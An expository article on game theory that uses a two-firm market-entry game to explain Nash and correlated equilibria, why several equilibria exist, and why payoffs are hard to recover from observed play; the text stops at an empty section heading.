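# Multiple Nash and correlated equilibria, and why payoffs are hard to recover from observed play

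## What is an equilibrium, and what does it mean to infer payoffs from one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A theorist usually starts with what every participant wants and works out how they will act. The standard answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In inverse game theory, an observer watches people or firms act, assumes that they are in equilibrium, and asks what they must want for that to be true. Economists use this approach on data about competing firms, auction designers on records of bids, and engineers on the movements of drivers and robots.

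The same payoffs can support several equilibria, and many different payoffs can lead to the same equilibrium, so we usually can't determine either one uniquely from the other. A game with two firms and two actions is enough to show both problems.

### The entry game

A game G = (N, (Aᵢ), (uᵢ)) consists of a set of players N and, for each player i, a finite list of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. An outcome a, also called a joint action, is one action from every player. The payoff uᵢ(a) is a number that measures how much player i values that outcome.

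In this example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. The first number in each cell is firm 1's payoff and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market that has room for only one. A firm that enters alone earns 2, two entrants lose 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns 0 whatever the other does. Both firms know all these payoffs and decide at the same time. Economists have studied versions of this game for decades. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, a survey by de Paula (2012), describes an early version by Bresnahan and Reiss, in which small businesses choose whether to enter local markets, and a still earlier one by Bjorn and Vuong, in which a husband and wife each decide whether to take paid work.

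### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A mixed strategy for player i assigns a probability sᵢ(a) ≥ 0 to each action a, with Σₐ sᵢ(a) = 1. Its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy has only one action in its support, as when a firm always enters.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. If s₋ᵢ denotes the others' strategies, then player i's strategy sᵢ is a best response when uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = maxₐ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ). The maximum only needs to cover single actions, because a mixture's expected payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

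In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others':

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a in Aᵢ.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave an equivalent test for equilibrium that is easier to use by hand. A player may put positive probability only on actions that are best responses to the other players' strategies, so all the actions in a player's support must give the same expected payoff.

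We can use this test to find every equilibrium of the entry game. Suppose firm 2 enters with probability q. Firm 1 then expects 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters if q is below 2/3, stays out if q is above it, and is indifferent at 2/3. Firm 2 faces the same threshold.

- If q is below 2/3, firm 1 enters for certain. Firm 2's best response to a certain entrant is to stay out, so q = 0. Firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out.
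- If q is above 2/3, firm 1 stays out. Firm 2 then enters for certain, so q = 1. Firm 2 is in and firm 1 is out.
- If q = 2/3, firm 2 is mixing, so it must be indifferent. That happens only if firm 1 also enters with probability 2/3.

These cases cover every value of q, so the game has exactly three Nash equilibria.

In the mixed equilibrium, a firm's entry rate depends only on its rival's payoffs, so an observer can't use it to learn about the firm's own. Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference*, give the general formula. Suppose each firm earns v if it enters alone and v + δ if both enter, with δ negative. Each firm then enters with probability v/(−δ), where v and δ are the other firm's. Here v = 2 and δ = −3 for both firms, so each enters with probability 2/3. If firm 2's payoffs from entering both rose by 0.5, to 2.5 alone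 and −0.5 together, firm 1 would enter with probability 5/6 and firm 2 would still enter with probability 2/3.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. His 1951 proof starts from any set of strategies. Each player adds weight to every action that would beat their current expected payoff, in proportion to the gain, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A player's worst action in use never beats their current payoff, so it gets no extra weight, and rescaling shrinks it if any other action gained weight. The strategies therefore stay the same only when no action offers any player a gain, which is the definition of equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged.

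The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not limit the number, and a player's expected payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another. Nash had already noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but that this can fail in other games. Here, firm 1's expected payoff is 2 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other two.

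### Correlated equilibrium

Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Robert Aumann, an economist and mathematician, dropped that requirement in 1974. In the version that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, sets out, chance draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately suggests to each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if a player told only their own part has no reason to disobey, given that the others obey. If P(a, b) is the probability that player i's part is a and the others' part is b, the condition is

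Σ_b P(a, b) · [uᵢ(a, b) − uᵢ(a′, b)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions a, a′ in Aᵢ.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two firms enters, and each firm hears only its own instruction. A firm told to enter knows that the other is staying out, so obeying earns 2 and disobeying earns 0. A firm told to stay out knows that the other is entering, so obeying earns 0 and disobeying earns −1. Neither firm gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. No pair of independent strategies produces this pattern, in which each firm enters half the time and they never both enter. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the special case in which P is a product of separate probabilities.

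| Equilibrium | Both enter | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Neither | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 in, firm 2 out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| Firm 2 in, firm 1 out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 2 |
| Each enters with probability 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0, 0 |
| Coin toss (correlated, not Nash) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1, 1 |

Aumann preferred correlated equilibrium for a reason besides its generality. A Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows the others' strategies, and Aumann found it hard to say why they would, especially when a game has several equilibria. His 1987 paper shows that correlated equilibrium follows from a weaker assumption, that the players start from the same beliefs about the world and each always chooses what is best given their own information. An observer who doubts that players randomise independently therefore has some grounds for assuming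 correlated equilibrium instead.

### From payoffs to play, and back

The forward problem is to find a game's equilibria from its payoffs. In the inverse game problem, we observe equilibrium play and look for payoffs that could have produced it.

Suppose an observer sees the two firms enter independently, each two-thirds of the time, and knows that staying out pays 0. Let m be the unknown payoff for entering alone and d the unknown payoff for entering together. Since each firm mixes, it must be indifferent between entering and staying out, so m/3 + 2d/3 = 0, or m = −2d. The true payoffs, 2 and −1, satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and −2, and 0 and 0. All-zero payoffs fit any observed play in any game, because nobody can gain by deviating when all outcomes are worth the same to everyone. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, rule them out by requiring that the numbers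 describing a player's payoffs sum to one. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, instead try to recover the feasible payoff set, meaning all payoffs for which the observed play is an equilibrium, and wait to choose one member until the application is known.

Economists want to know payoffs because payoffs should stay the same when circumstances change. A table of which airlines fly which routes describes the present market, but a researcher who can estimate what each airline gains from a route, and loses when a rival joins it, can also work out what a merger might do. Ciliberto and Tamer's study of US airlines, which de Paula uses as an illustration, treats each route as a separate entry game and relates profits to factors such as local population, income and the distance to the airline's nearest hub.

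Auction designers need to know what bidders would be willing to pay, but bids are an imperfect guide. Designers can infer valuations by assuming equilibrium, but that is a strong assumption, and conclusions about payoffs are only as good as the case for it. Some designers prefer to assume less. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026) bounds bidders' valuations by assuming that nobody bids above their own valuation and that bidders drop out once they would gain less by winning now than they would lose in later opportunities. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of Canada's sale of 3800 MHz radio spectrum, assumes that bidders are myopic, infers their valuations from round-by-round bids, then reruns the auction in simulation under other rules.

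In robotics, the inference may have to happen within a fraction of a second. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an oncoming vehicle at a junction and must judge whether the other driver means to go straight or turn left. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) fit payoffs to simulated drivers who yield or proceed at junctions without signals, a two-by-two game like the entry game. Drivers may also be wrong about each other. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) describes two drivers who each misjudge which lane the other wants, so both wait, leaving them deadlocked. An observer who assumed that they understood each other would draw the wrong conclusions about what they want.

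### Three sources of difficulty

**One game can have many equilibria.** Suppose a hundred towns each have the same two firms, with the payoffs in the table above. Firm 1 is alone in the market in sixty towns and firm 2 in forty, only because the firms have settled on different equilibria. An observer who overlooks this will look for a difference in profitability between the towns that does not exist. The split depends on an equilibrium selection rule, which is whatever determines the equilibrium the players end up in when there are several. The usual entry model has no such rule, as *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) notes, so it gives a list of possible outcomes without a probability for each.

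**One equilibrium fits many payoffs.** Econometricians call payoffs identified if unlimited, error-free data would leave only one possible value, and partially identified if such data would narrow them to a set of values. In the mixed equilibrium above, the observer learns only that m = −2d, so m and d are partially identified. Watching the same firms play the same equilibrium a million more times would not show whether m and d are 2 and −1 or 4 and −2. The set can still be useful if the observer also knows that entering alone is profitable, because m = −2d then implies that a second entrant turns that profit into a loss half as large.

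**Searching over payoffs and equilibria together takes a lot of computation.** Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, or a fixed point of the kind that Nash's proof relies on. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard or PPAD-hard problem.

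The two labels differ because an equilibrium always exists. NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this point to explain why the search for an equilibrium needs its own class, PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, with later improvements by Chen and Deng, showed that the search is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. There is less evidence that PPAD-hard problems are intractable than there is for NP-hard ones. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) counts only a handful of problems known to be PPAD-complete, against thousands for NP. But an observer rarely wants just any equilibrium, and finding a particular one, such as the one with the highest payoff for a given player, is NP-hard, according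 to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008). Both labels describe the worst case over all games, and some games are easy to solve, like the entry game, which took a few lines.

Fitting payoffs to a known equilibrium can be much easier than finding an equilibrium. The inequality for correlated equilibrium multiplies the probabilities P by the payoffs u. If the observer knows P, only u is unknown, so the inequalities are linear and standard software solves them quickly. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this remains fast for many families of games with large numbers of players, provided that the observer knows the structure of the game, such as which players affect one another. If P is also unknown, the inequality multiplies one unknown by another and is no longer linear. Each candidate set of payoffs then has its own equilibrium problem, so the search becomes a bilevel optimisation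 problem, with one problem nested inside another.

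## Why do so many games have more than one Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of expectations that come true when everyone acts on them. Payoffs determine a player's best response to each expectation, but not which expectation the player holds. In the entry game, if both firms expect only firm 1 to enter, firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out, as expected. If both expect only firm 2 to enter, the same payoffs lead to the opposite outcome, and their expectations are again correct.

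This happens because the firms' responses reinforce each other. Firm 1's entry keeps firm 2 out, and firm 2's absence makes entry worthwhile for firm 1. Other games, such as penalty kicks, lack this reinforcement. The kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open, and the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side of the shot. Whichever sides they choose, one of them would want to switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

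### Supports and indifference

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game means choosing a support for each player and then solving for the probabilities. As in the entry game, each player's indifference determines the other's mixture. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, turns this into a procedure that finds every equilibrium of a game without payoff ties:

1. Choose a support for each player, with the same number of actions in both. Without ties, no equilibrium has supports of different sizes.
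2. Find the probabilities for player 2 that make all the actions in player 1's support pay the same, and the probabilities for player 1 that do this for player 2.
3. Discard the result if any probability is negative or if an action outside a support pays more than the actions in it.

The last check matters because actions with equal payoffs may not be the player's best ones. In one of von Stengel's examples, two actions each give a player 3, but a third gives 3.5.

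Two friends, players 1 and 2, each choose one of three meeting places without talking first. Each earns 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If player 2 goes to place j with probability yⱼ, player 1's expected payoff from going there is yⱼ. In equilibrium, player 1 therefore goes only to the places player 2 is most likely to choose, which rules out any place player 2 never goes. The same holds with the players swapped, so both choose from the same set of places, and each must choose every place in that set with equal probability. This gives one equilibrium for each nonempty set of places.

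| Places in use | Each player's probabilities | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

With n places, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of places. It has 1,023 equilibria with ten places and more than a million with twenty, although its rules still take only one sentence to state.

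### Why the number is usually odd

The entry game has three equilibria and the meeting game has seven. Every two-player game without payoff ties has an odd number of equilibria, and the proof gives a way to find one.

Each action in the game has its own label. A player's strategy carries the labels of that player's actions that it never uses and of the other player's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every label appears on at least one of the two strategies, because every action is then either unplayed or a best response, which is the complementarity condition.

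In the entry game, let label 1 stand for "firm 1 enters", 2 for "firm 1 stays out", 3 for "firm 2 enters" and 4 for "firm 2 stays out". If firm 1 never enters, its strategy has label 1, for the action it never takes, and label 3, because firm 2's best response is to enter. Only three entry probabilities give a firm's strategy two labels.

| Probability of entering | Firm 1's labels | Firm 2's labels |
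|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2/3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

The two firms' strategies form an equilibrium when they have all four labels between them. This happens when firm 1 is at 0 and firm 2 is at 1, when firm 1 is at 1 and firm 2 is at 0, and when both firms are at 2/3. These are the three equilibria from the first section.

The proof treats strategies as points in a geometric shape. Add 2 to every payoff, which changes no decision but makes all payoffs positive. Write x₁ for the weight that firm 1 puts on entering and x₂ for the weight on staying out. Firm 2 then gets x₁ + 4x₂ from entering and 2x₁ + 2x₂ from staying out. Firm 1's best-response polytope is the set of points that satisfy

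x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1.

These four inequalities enclose a four-sided figure whose sides are labeled 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Dividing the weights by their sum, which need not be one, turns them back into probabilities, so the corners (0, 1/4), (1/3, 1/6) and (1/2, 0) correspond to entry probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1. Firm 2's polytope has the same shape. In larger games, a player's polytope has one dimension for each of that player's actions.

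The fourth corner, (0, 0), is not a strategy, since all its weights are zero. But if both firms are at (0, 0), firm 1's point carries labels 1 and 2 and firm 2's carries 3 and 4, so the pair has every label. Game theorists call it the artificial equilibrium. An algorithm that Lemke and Howson published in 1964 starts there and lets one label go missing, say label 1:

1. Firm 1's point leaves the side with label 1 and moves along the side with label 2 until it reaches (1/2, 0), where it picks up label 4.
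2. Firm 2's point already has label 4, so it can give that label up. It moves along the side with label 3 until it reaches (0, 1/4), where it picks up label 1.
3. Every label is present again. Firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out, which is a Nash equilibrium.

The path can continue in only one way at each step, so it can't branch or loop back, and it can end only at another pair with every label. If we start instead from the equilibrium in which firm 2 is in and firm 1 is out, and again drop label 1, the same rule leads to the mixed equilibrium. The four complete pairs are therefore the ends of two paths.

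Any two-player game without payoff ties has an odd number of Nash equilibria. The complete pairs are the ends of paths, and each path has two ends, so the number of complete pairs is even. One of these pairs is artificial, and the rest are the Nash equilibria. If two equilibria of such a game are known, there must be at least one more. This parity argument is also the origin of the complexity class PPAD.

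### Games with infinitely many equilibria

Von Stengel calls a two-player game degenerate if some strategy has more best responses than it has actions in its support. The entry game becomes degenerate if firm 2 breaks even, instead of losing 1, when both firms enter. If firm 1 enters for certain, firm 2 then earns 0 whether or not it enters, so any probability of entering is a best response. Firm 1 is still willing to enter as long as that probability is at most 2/3, so every value from 0 to 2/3 gives a different Nash equilibrium. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for solving games, works through a two-by-two example with the same pattern.

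Von Stengel shows that a finite number of extreme equilibria determine the whole set of equilibria, even when that set is infinite. Here the extremes of the range are the equilibria in which firm 2 enters with probability 0 and with probability 2/3.

Degeneracy depends on an exact tie, which a tiny change to the payoffs can break. If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of such a tie is zero. The all-zero payoffs from the first section are the extreme case.

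### The largest possible number

In a two-player game without ties, each equilibrium uses a different corner of each player's polytope, so there are at most as many equilibria as either polytope has corners, minus one for the artificial equilibrium. In the 1990s Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured a tighter upper limit for such games when each player has n actions, namely the 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria of the meeting game. They also showed that every odd number from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1 occurs in some game of that size, as *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts.

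| Actions per player | Meeting game | Limit from counting corners | Actual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 41 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 111 | at least 75 |

For n up to 3, the conjecture follows directly from the corner count. Hans Keiding, and independently Andrew McLennan and In-Uck Park, proved it for n = 4 in the late 1990s. In 1999 von Stengel showed that it fails from n = 6 onwards. He used polytopes with the largest possible number of corners and chose their labels so that a large share of the corners became equilibria. His six-by-six game has 75 equilibria, and the number in his construction grows roughly like 2.414ⁿ for large n.

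The case n = 5 stayed open until Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2025) proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that the maximum is 31. Their proof relies on a sign, +1 or −1, that Lloyd Shapley attached to each equilibrium in 1974. The two ends of a Lemke–Howson path always have opposite signs, and so do any two equilibrium corners that share an edge. A triangular face can therefore contain at most two equilibria, and the same rule limits how many can fit on a whole polytope. A computer checked this limit for all 159,375 polytopes of the right size in which every two sides touch. For the remaining polytopes, which have at most 40 corners, the proof applies the limit to a pair of sides that do not touch.

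Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, turned to games in which one player has more actions than the other. If player 1 has three actions and player 2 has n, the maximum is 2n + 1 for n = 3 and for every n from 5 up. For n = 4 it is 7. One of their examples, with three actions against six, has 13 equilibria and is simple enough to describe in words. Player 1 picks a number from 1 to 3 and earns 1 if player 2 picks the same number. Player 2 picks a number and also makes a bet. A bold bet pays 9 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't, and a cautious bet pays 2 if they match and 4 if they don't. The equilibria are:

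- three in which player 1 always picks the same number and player 2 bets boldly on it;
- three in which both players split evenly between two numbers and player 2 bets boldly;
- seven in which player 1 uses all three numbers and player 2 picks each a third of the time, always making the same kind of bet on a given number.

There are eight ways to assign a bold or cautious bet to three numbers, and all of them give an equilibrium except bold bets on all three. That assignment would require Player 1 to pick each number equally often, and a cautious bet would then have a higher payoff (10/3) than a bold one (3).

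When one player has four actions and the other has five, counting corners gives an upper bound of 26 equilibria, but the true maximum is 17. Three mathematicians proved this by narrowing the candidates to 39 polytopes for one player and 68 for the other, then using a computer to test every labelling of each pair. If one player's number of actions is fixed, the maximum grows only as a power of the other's, so it can grow exponentially only when both numbers increase.

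We can learn little from these records about the games an economist is likely to meet. The payoffs in the largest constructions vary widely in size and must be very exact, because rounding them changes the number of equilibria. The number of digits they need seems to grow in proportion to the number of actions. Ickstadt and colleagues think such games are unlikely to arise in practice. The meeting game avoids this problem because its payoffs are all 0 or 1.

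### Games with random payoffs

Games with random payoffs show what is typical better than record-setting games do. McLennan (2005), in *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game*, derived a formula for the average number of equilibria on any given supports, for any number of players. Roberts uses a two-player version in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*. If two players have 100 actions each and all payoffs are independent draws from a normal distribution, the game has about 298 billion equilibria on average. In a typical equilibrium, each player mixes over about 32 of the 100 actions.

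Pure equilibria are much rarer. With independent payoffs, a game has one on average, whatever its size. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) summarises results showing that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or actions grows. About 37% of large random games therefore have no pure equilibrium, and about 26% have two or more.

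The number of equilibria also depends on how far the players' interests agree. In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, Berg and Weigt varied the correlation between the players' payoffs, using methods from statistical physics. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, a random game has a single equilibrium. The number rises steadily as interests align and is highest when both players receive the same payoff. For 100-by-100 games with shared payoffs drawn from a distribution with more extreme values than the normal, Roberts finds an average of about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ equilibria.

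Berg and Weigt checked whether a few games with enormous counts could account for these averages, and found that the growth rate for a typical game is within 3% of the rate for the average. Real payoffs, however, are not independent draws. In the entry game, for instance, a rival's entry always lowers a firm's profit, and this kind of structure can produce more equilibria or fewer.

### Small changes do not remove strict equilibria

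In a strict equilibrium, every player would lose by deviating alone. Both pure equilibria of the entry game are strict. When firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out, firm 1 would lose 2 by leaving and firm 2 would lose 1 by entering. Since each loss is the difference between two payoffs, both equilibria survive if every payoff changes by less than 1/2. More generally, both exist whenever entering alone is profitable and entering together is not.

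The mixed equilibrium also still exists after small changes in payoffs, but its probabilities shift. For example, when firm 2's payoffs rose, firm 1's entry rate rose from 2/3 to 5/6. An observer therefore can't dismiss multiple equilibria as a coincidence that would disappear if payoffs were measured more accurately.

### Games with only one equilibrium

There is no known fast method for checking whether an arbitrary game has just one equilibrium, but some classes of game guarantee it.

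A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting actions that are worse than another action, whatever the other players do, leaves each player with one action. No equilibrium uses a deleted action, so the remaining outcome is the only equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 has such low costs that it earns 0.5 even when both firms enter. Entering is then always better for firm 1 than staying out. Once we delete "firm 1 stays out", firm 2 would lose 1 by entering and earn 0 by staying out, so it stays out.

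Strictly monotone games are another such class. They involve choices on a continuous scale, such as how much to produce. Let xᵢ be player i's choice, and let ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) be the rate at which player i's payoff rises as xᵢ rises. The game is strictly monotone if, for every two different sets of choices x and y,

Σᵢ (∇ᵢuᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. At x, no player can gain by moving towards y, so ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0. At y, no player can gain by moving towards x, so −∇ᵢuᵢ(y) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities over all players makes the sum above at least zero, which contradicts the condition. So there can't be two equilibria.

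For example, suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts they produce. As firm 1 produces more, its profit rises at the rate 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, so an extra unit of its own output lowers this rate twice as much as an extra unit of its rival's. The condition holds, and the only equilibrium is for each firm to produce 4.

A game with a finite list of actions never meets this condition, even with mixed strategies. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the sum in the condition is exactly zero when only one player's strategy changes. In a two-player zero-sum game the sum is always zero, and the equilibrium is typically, but not always, unique. Games only slightly more general than zero-sum games can have many equilibria. Von Stengel (2012), in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*, constructed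 n × n games with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria in which the two players' payoffs add up to a number for the row times a number for the column, rather than to zero.

### Repetition adds equilibria

A game with one equilibrium can have infinitely many when the same players repeat it. Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price every month. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. In a single month, a firm earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge it.

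Now suppose the game continues indefinitely and each firm values next month's profit at a fraction β of this month's. Each firm charges the high price until either one charges the low price, and after that both charge the low price forever. Continuing to charge the high price is worth 2/(1 − β). Undercutting is worth 3 now and 1 in every later month, or 3 + β/(1 − β) in total. When β is at least 1/2, undercutting is no more profitable, so both firms charging the high price every month is an equilibrium outcome. Both firms charging the low price every month is still an equilibrium.

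The folk theorem generalises this. Suppose some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them those same average payoffs. In the pricing game that lowest payoff is 1, so patient firms could, for example, take turns undercutting each other in equilibrium and average about 1.5 each.

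Anyone inferring payoffs from prices must therefore first decide whether the firms are playing once or repeatedly. An observer who treated each month as a separate game and saw two high prices would conclude that undercutting pays at most 2, when it pays 3.

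## Why do correlated equilibria form a whole region?

The three Nash equilibria of the entry game are isolated points, but its correlated equilibria fill a solid region, with infinitely many others between any two of them. This is because the players' strategies must be independent in a Nash equilibrium, while a correlated equilibrium only has to satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

The suggestions can come from a mediator or from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, the example in *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018), or a trade newspaper that two firms both read. Aumann's 1974 definition let players learn anything from their signals, but he later showed that suggested actions alone allow the same distributions over outcomes.

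Aumann also argues that rational players with a common prior must be in correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium describes rational play under some pattern of information. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls the common prior controversial. If firms can start from different beliefs, both can rationally enter every time, each wrongly expecting the other to stay out. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which two players with different priors each expect to win 3 from the other. He defends the assumption by arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

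### The obedience inequalities

Suppose a mediator draws an outcome of the entry game and suggests to each firm its action in that outcome. Let b be the probability that both firms enter, f₁ that only firm 1 does, f₂ that only firm 2 does, and n that neither does. If the mediator suggests that firm 1 enter, entering earns it −1 when firm 2 gets the same suggestion and 2 when it doesn't. Staying out earns 0, so firm 1 obeys if 2f₁ − b ≥ 0. The conditions for the other three suggestions follow in the same way.

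| Suggestion | The firm obeys if |
|---|---|
| Firm 1: enter | 2f₁ ≥ b |
| Firm 1: stay out | f₂ ≥ 2n |
| Firm 2: enter | 2f₂ ≥ b |
| Firm 2: stay out | f₁ ≥ 2n |

The payoffs are fixed coefficients in these conditions, so each condition is linear in the probabilities. Each condition makes a flat cut through the set of all distributions, and the distributions that satisfy every condition form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Since the four probabilities sum to one, the polytope here is three-dimensional, and we can list its corners.

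| Corner | Both enter | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Neither | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, firm 1 in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| Nash, firm 2 in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 2 |
| Nash, mixed | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0, 0 |
| Never both in | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 4/5, 4/5 |
| Never both out | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The three Nash equilibria form a triangle, and the polytope's other two corners lie on opposite sides of it, so the polytope looks like two pyramids that share a base. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, find the same shape for two drivers at a crossing who each gain 1 by driving on alone and lose 99 in a crash. In the entry game, the polytope takes up 13/90 (about 14%) of the volume of all possible distributions.

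Larger games have the same kind of region in more dimensions. A game with two players and ten actions each has 180 obedience inequalities on 100 probabilities. Software can quickly find a point in such a region when a table lists the payoffs. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ease does not extend to some games with very large action sets.

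### Mixtures of Nash equilibria

Every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the probability that player i plays a while the others play b is sᵢ(a)·s₋ᵢ(b), so the obedience inequality becomes

sᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the obedience inequalities. If player i never plays a, the left side is zero. Otherwise a is a best response, so the bracket is nonnegative. Suppose P and Q are the distributions of two Nash equilibria, and a mixture plays P with probability λ and Q otherwise. The left side of each obedience inequality for the mixture is λ times its value at P plus (1 − λ) times its value at Q. Both values are nonnegative, so the sum is too. The same argument covers mixtures of any number of equilibria.

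In practice, a mixture arises when all players use a public signal to choose which Nash equilibrium to play. It also arises when an observer pools data. In the hundred towns from the first section, the pooled frequencies, f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 0.4, satisfy all four inequalities although no town uses a mediator. This relies on the towns having the same payoffs.

### A correlated equilibrium that no mixture produces

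Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both firms enter, only firm 1 enters, or only firm 2 enters. Then b = f₁ = f₂ = 1/3 and n = 0. The two conditions for entering require 2/3 ≥ 1/3, and the two for staying out require 1/3 ≥ 0, so all four hold. A firm told to enter knows that its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out, so it expects (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 from obeying. A firm told to stay out knows that its rival is entering and that it would lose 1 by entering too. Averaged over all suggestions, each firm expects (2 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, compared with 0 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

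No mixture of Nash equilibria gives this distribution. The market is sometimes empty in the mixed equilibrium but never under the mediator, so the mixture would have to put zero weight on the mixed equilibrium. But the other two equilibria never have both firms in the market, which happens a third of the time here. Every mixture of the three Nash equilibria has b = 4n, so the mixtures make up only a triangle inside the polytope. The triangle has no volume, so almost all correlated equilibria lie off it.

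The extra equilibria do not raise the firms' joint profit in this game, since a coin toss between the two pure equilibria already gives them 1 each. In other games they can, as in Aumann's example, where two players each choose to yield or press on. Both get 6 if both yield, and both get 0 if both press on. Otherwise the one who presses on gets 7 and the other gets 2. The correlated equilibrium that puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except both pressing on gives each player an expected payoff of 5. The Nash payoffs are (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). Each pair adds up to less than 10, so no mixture of them can give both players 5.

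### Where the Nash equilibria lie

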